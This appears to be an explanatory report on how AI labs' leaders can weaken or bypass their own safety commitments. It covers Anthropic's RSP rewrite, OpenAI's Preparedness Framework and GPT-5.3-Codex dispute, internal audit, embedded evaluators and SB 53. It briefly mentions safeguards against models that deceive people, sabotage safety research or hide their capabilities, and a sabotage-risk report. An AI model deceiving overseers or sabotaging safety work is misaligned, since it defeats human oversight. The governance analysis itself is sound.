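The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. The Trust could advise on the changes but not veto them. The announcement of version 3.0 does not include the directors' votes or the Trust's advice.

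Under version 3.0, the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model mainly because other companies' models are just as dangerous. Yet Anthropic only had to consult the Trust when it relied on a similar argument about competitors to rewrite the whole policy.

Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object in advance. The new text allows this, but in version 2.2 Anthropic had promised to update the public text before a change took effect. The difference may be a matter of hours, but a month's notice would have let employees and researchers comment on a change to a promise some of them had relied on.

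Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, tightening it in some places and loosening it in others. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to ask for outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 cut the minimum audience for the full, unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 people. In version 3.0, Anthropic had relied on the larger audience to notice if the public version left out something important.

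### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's central argument in version 3.0 was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. It had expected a model to cross a threshold in a way that would convince other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had acted slowly,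 and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and the level above it loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That choice counts in its favour, because with loose definitions the pause promise would have stayed in the policy without ever applying, and outsiders would have found the weakening much harder to see.

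Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had pushed for the change for about a year. He defended it at length and did not present it as a reluctant concession. He argued that a unilateral pause might sometimes be right, but that nobody could specify in advance when it would be, and that a company bound by a bad commitment would waste effort on the wrong safeguards. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

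Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the old policy put great pressure on him to conclude that models fell short of the higher risk thresholds. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one, the policy would have required a very expensive response and perhaps a pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Auditors watch for the same bias in managers' estimates. They usually have the estimates checked independently, whereas Anthropic removed much of what depended on its assessments. That probably makes honest reporting easier, but it also means that an alarming report has fewer automatic consequences.

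### The critics

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably after studying it. They think the competitive problem is real, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote when the time came, or drop it and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because using the footnote would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that it contributed little to the risk.

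They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Deploying without the promised safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and they doubt that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would get the same reaction. They also criticise Anthropic for failing to correct people who believed the pause was binding. Anthropic added to the confusion in version 3.0 by writing that the previous policy had applied "without regard to" what other developers did, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote.

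Another worry is that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but leave out the new reports. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that more than one company had retreated by July, though that does not establish that Anthropic started the trend.

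Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected instead that Anthropic had always focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of harm from current products. In her view, the old promise had never restrained the company much, and Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

The most public attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using safety branding to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the Center had "joined" the coalition behind the statement. Six days later, the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said the Center had led the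 statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Verdon with e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress. Soares and Verdon are unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause. Some signatories run AI companies.

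The accusation that Anthropic changed its policy "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published the new policy, explained it in a long announcement and logged the later amendments. But the word "pause" does not appear in the announcement, even though Karnofsky regarded the end of the implied pause commitment as the biggest change. The accusation fits October 2024 better, when Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote and left that change out of the changelog.

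### Amendment and override

The February 2026 rewrite was an open amendment, meaning a published change to a safety policy by those with authority to make it. It was not override under COSO's definition, because the people who made it followed the policy's own procedure for changes and so did not depart from a prescribed control. The other questions drawn from COSO either support this conclusion or do little to settle it. Anthropic's leaders could direct others, but they put the change on record and gave reasons that independent researchers found plausible.

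COSO lists raising a company's market value before a public offering among the illegitimate purposes for overriding controls. Anthropic went public nine months after rewriting its safety policy, raising more than $81 billion, but there is no evidence that the offering motivated the change. A promise to stop training would have been awkward to explain to investors, but so was publicly admitting that the company had withdrawn it.

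However, the definition excludes open amendments that leave a model just as exposed as a secret breach would. If Anthropic had kept version 2.2 of its policy and trained a model that needed ASL-4 security, and its chief executive had secretly ordered staff to carry on without that security, that would have been override. After an open amendment, the company can train the same model with the same security, under the same pressure from competitors, without breaking a rule. The public knows more in the second case and can complain or take its business elsewhere, but the model is no better protected against theft.

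Nobody has alleged fraud, but the fraud triangle from AS 2401 is useful here. Competition supplies the pressure, and authority over the policy supplies the opportunity. Rationalisation is harder to judge. "The world is less safe if we stop" may be true, but a company that did not want to stop would also tell itself this. One test is whether the company follows the argument when doing so is to its disadvantage. Williams and Freund apply a version of this test to Anthropic. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing hard for regulation that binds everyone, and they find that it is doing less than its own argument requires.

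Anthropic recognises that a chief executive may try to get round a control. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, it recommends that the industry adopt restrictions to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading limits on the use of very powerful models. It did not promise to adopt these restrictions if other companies did not, but it did promise to keep records of its critical development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders.

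### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI gives its chief executive similar authority. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI also wrote in its policy that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether they are met.

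The dispute of February 2026 was about how to interpret the framework. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the framework. OpenAI was cautious in classifying the model. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High.

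Under the framework, a High rating for cybersecurity can also require safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken California's AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently over long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

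OpenAI may well be right about what it originally meant, and it stated its reading openly in the safety report released with the model. But it also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks", which at least raises the question of how much independence would count under the rule. OpenAI clarified the rule when the stricter reading would have required more work before a release. A clarification published six months earlier, with no model awaiting release, would have been more convincing.

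OpenAI departed from a prescribed control if the Midas Project's reading is correct, but not if its own is. Even a departure would not be override if it came from an honest misreading, because override requires an illegitimate purpose. Anthropic had already stated in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy that, where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the text in the next update.

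### Who writes the rule

The comparison with accounting is weakest here. Companies write many of their own procedures, and WorldCom could have abolished its form for approving capital spending, but it would still have had to report its costs under accounting rules set by others. If Scott Sullivan could have written those rules, he could have published a new definition of an asset and reported the same 42% ratio without overriding any controls.

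The leaders of an AI lab are much closer to that position. Anthropic's chief executive helps to propose the policy, interpret it and decide whether a model satisfies it, though the board must approve changes. Williams and Freund write that, with the new goals and reports, Anthropic is "grading its own homework". A lab's restraints can therefore weaken steadily for years without a single override. To detect this, an investigator would have to compare successive versions of a safety policy over several years and see whether the changes keep favouring the company, as auditors do with managers' estimates.

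## Checks on executives: internal audit, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

At a public company, the directors on the audit committee are responsible for guarding against override by executives. The AICPA coined its "Achilles' heel" label in *Management override of internal controls* (2005), its advice to these directors. The AICPA's antifraud task force wrote the advice, according to Compliance Week. AI labs have begun to build comparable checks on their safety decisions, though executives still set many of the terms of those checks.

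### The AICPA's advice to directors

Accounting Today's *AICPA Issues Guidance on Management Override Of Internal Controls, Whistleblower Issues* lists the six actions the AICPA recommended. The details below come from the 2016 edition of the guidance, which the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Californian water agency, reprinted in its board briefing, *Audit Committee Package* (2017).

- Stay sceptical, because override is mostly the work of "good executives gone bad".
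- Learn what drives the company's results and how managers plan to react if those results disappoint.
- Discuss, partly without managers in the room, how somebody could commit fraud at the company and hide it.
- Use the code of conduct as a yardstick for the company's culture, with the help of staff surveys.
- Maintain a vigorous whistleblower programme.
- Build a network of sources beyond senior management, including auditors, the committee that sets executives' pay, and key employees.

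The AICPA attributes only about 19% of reported fraud cases to owners and executives, but the median loss in those cases was more than $700,000, against about $65,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. Frauds by owners and executives also took a median of 24 months to discover, twice as long as those by employees.

The AICPA wants every complaint about senior managers to reach the audit committee without a manager filtering it first. Tips are the most common way of discovering fraud. In a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips uncovered 47.3% of cases at organisations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without. Organisations with hotlines probably have better controls elsewhere too, so hotlines may not account for the whole difference. Also, most of the cases involved people below executive level.

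OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's test in India only by chance, and a wider network of sources would have helped them. The AICPA advises directors to meet managers one or two levels below the top, who are the most likely to know of an override, and to look for inconsistencies in what different people tell them. Regular private meetings with Mira Murati and her colleagues would have made the board less reliant on chance.

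### Internal audit as the third line

Internal audit eventually exposed the fraud at WorldCom, even though staff there understood that it reported to the finance chief responsible. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI labs should have such a team, independent of senior management and reporting to the board. He bases the case on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. At a lab, it would work roughly as follows:

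1. Research and product teams build and release models, and are responsible for managing the risks.
2. Risk, security and compliance staff advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check whether everyone else's risk management works, and report to the board.

Directors need internal auditors because most of them work part-time and get their information from the executives they supervise. A chief risk officer can tell directors how dangerous a model is, while the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust the risk officer's methods.

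Schuett suggests that internal auditors oversee discussions of test results, since researchers who want to release a model may play down worrying results. Auditors could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a lab follows its safety policy in practice or only formally. They could also protect whistleblowers. An engineer whose boss threatened to fire them for reporting a danger could go to internal audit, which would take the matter to the board without sending sensitive information outside the company.

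Internal audit's main weakness, which Schuett acknowledges, is that senior managers can capture it. Auditors may formally report to the board while executives find informal ways to influence them. To prevent this, the AICPA recommends that the audit committee oversee the internal audit budget, meet privately with the head of internal audit at each of its meetings, and have the final say on dismissing or transferring senior audit staff. Schuett adds that labs need outside auditors as well, and that few people know both auditing and advanced AI.

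He doubts that anyone can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome at OpenAI in 2023. It could not have stopped the staff from threatening to leave, but it could probably have helped with one part of the dispute. An auditor could have compared what Sam Altman told the directors about the three GPT-4 enhancements with the Deployment Safety Board's records.

### Designing the audit

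Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the design of that function into four choices: what auditors examine, who employs them, how often they work and what they may see.

Auditors could examine the models, the technical systems around them, or the company's governance. Gomez and colleagues list "override controls" under governance, beside release gates and board oversight. Writers on AI rarely come this close to the auditors' term, "management override of controls". Governance audits are the cheapest kind because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but good paperwork can hide technical failure. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

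Several of the tests that Gomez and colleagues propose would be useful for finding override. Auditors could look for a release that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns recorded in the board's minutes, or use cryptographic checks to confirm that the released model is the one the lab tested. They could also look for occasions when the safety policy stopped or changed a decision. If there are none, the lab may have been cautious from the start, or it may not be applying the policy.

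Major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between one annual audit and the next. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits are enough for governance, which changes slowly, but would add six-to-eight-week reviews when something goes wrong, such as a release without the required safety approval. They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This keeps the most sensitive material inside the company and makes the results more credible than those of a purely internal audit.

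The most important choice for detecting override may be which documents and people auditors can access. Auditors can confirm from policies and organisation charts that a control exists, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether people obey it.

### What twelve companies have promised

Few companies have given internal auditors a clear role in AI safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0%, for no mention of a practice, to 100%. Two researchers first scored the policies, and two more checked the scores for consistency between companies.

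Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On internal audit, seven companies scored 0%: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because its safety policy is subject to independent internal audit. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25%.

A company can score 0% and still have internal auditors. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are large listed companies and very likely have auditors who check their accounts, but their safety policies give those auditors no role. Stelling and colleagues looked only at published policies, so they could not tell whether a company did more or less than it promised. They scored Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its policy, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place overall.

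Some of the other checks were stronger. OpenAI scored 90% for its board's oversight of safety decisions, but its Safety Advisory Group scored only 50% for challenging management, and OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic scored 90% for letting staff report breaches anonymously, with a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The AICPA would send the board complaints about any senior manager, including the chief executive. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

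### The override tests at an invented lab

No auditing standard requires anyone to test a lab's safety decisions for override, but the three tests in AS 2401 can be applied to them fairly easily. The lab and the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a lab's safety committee must approve every release, but the chief executive can grant written exceptions. An internal auditor reviewing the past year starts with the log of exceptions, the lab's nearest equivalent to journal entries. Executives might leave an exception out, so she takes her own list of releases from the servers and finds 14. The committee approved 11 and two more are in the log as exceptions, which leaves one with neither. An engineer tells her that the head of product wanted that model out before a sales conference and said approval was "coming". She also checks the two logged exceptions for weak explanations, unusual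 signatories and reasons written after the release.

Next, she compares the lab's risk estimates with what happened. The lab may release a model only if it estimates that fewer than 2% of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards will succeed. For eight releases, the estimates were between 1.5% and 1.9%, but the actual rates were all above 2%. All eight errors favoured release. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256.

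That figure is not the probability that the staff were honest, and there are at least three innocent explanations for the pattern:

- The lab may have used the same flawed test every time, in which case the errors were not independent.
- Attackers may have learned new methods after each release.
- The lab only released models with low estimates. Suppose the true rate was 2.1% for every model, and the estimates fell above and below it at random. The lab would have held back the models with high estimates, and every model it released would have turned out worse than expected, without any bias.

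The auditor can check the last explanation by testing the models that the lab held back. She can also read earlier drafts of the estimates. If an estimate fell from 2.4% to 1.9% after a meeting with the chief executive, without any new data, neither a flawed test nor cleverer attackers would explain the change.

Finally, she looks for unusual releases. The rules exempt previews for up to 1,000 testers from committee review. In June the lab gave a preview to a single tester, a telephone company, which offered it to 300,000 customers. The paperwork is in order, so she asks what business purpose the arrangement served. If the only advantage of calling it a preview was avoiding the committee, the lab followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. She would then ask who proposed it and whether the directors knew.

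### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators do not work for the executives they may need to criticise, but they have usually depended on the lab for information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence.

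Anthropic went much further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

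Both arrangements offer evaluators more independence than Stelling and colleagues found in any published policy. They could help detect override if the evaluators can talk freely to staff and the agreed scope covers decisions as well as models. An assessor OpenAI brought in only to study a model's behaviour would have little reason to ask who approved its release.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot refuse them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Both companies have good reasons to redact some material, such as details of their security, but an executive who has overridden a control should not decide what readers see. Sending the unredacted reports to a board committee would reduce the risk of an executive using redactions to hide an override.

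### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before it announced those agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved METR. It announced the dismissals on Thursday, 1 October 2026, although some accounts give the date as 9 October. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, reported OpenAI's confirmation that day. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published the next morning, also dated the dismissals to that Thursday.

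OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It said an internal investigation found that they had gone "outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". Riley cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press reported that they accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals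 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a procedure while doing what they believed their jobs required. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what the procedure allowed. Enforcing a confidentiality rule is not in itself override, but other employees may now avoid evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them where to look. OpenAI's explanation would be easier to accept if a board committee had to approve the dismissal of staff who deal with evaluators, as the AICPA recommends for senior internal auditors.

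Top researchers have some power because they are scarce and expensive to replace. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. At Anthropic, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. But this kind of pressure is an unreliable control, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they used it to bring Altman back.

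### What the law adds

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Commitment 8 of the Code requires a company to define and document who is responsible for assessing whether its risk management works, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can choose who does the assessment. The Code would accept an internal audit team but does not require one.

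California's SB 53, the law that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

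SB 53 therefore makes some overrides illegal, because a company that secretly skipped a safeguard in its published framework would risk a penalty. Companies can still lawfully amend the framework in the open, however, and the penalty gives them a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break. The maximum penalty is also small for companies of this size, and Anthropic raised about 81,000 times that amount in its public offering.

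The law's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who supervises them or has the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. That exception serves much the same purpose as the AICPA's rule against letting managers filter complaints about themselves.

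SB 53's list of people to whom employees may report does not include private evaluators. If an employee believed that an executive had overridden a safety review, the law would protect them for telling the attorney general, but not for telling METR.
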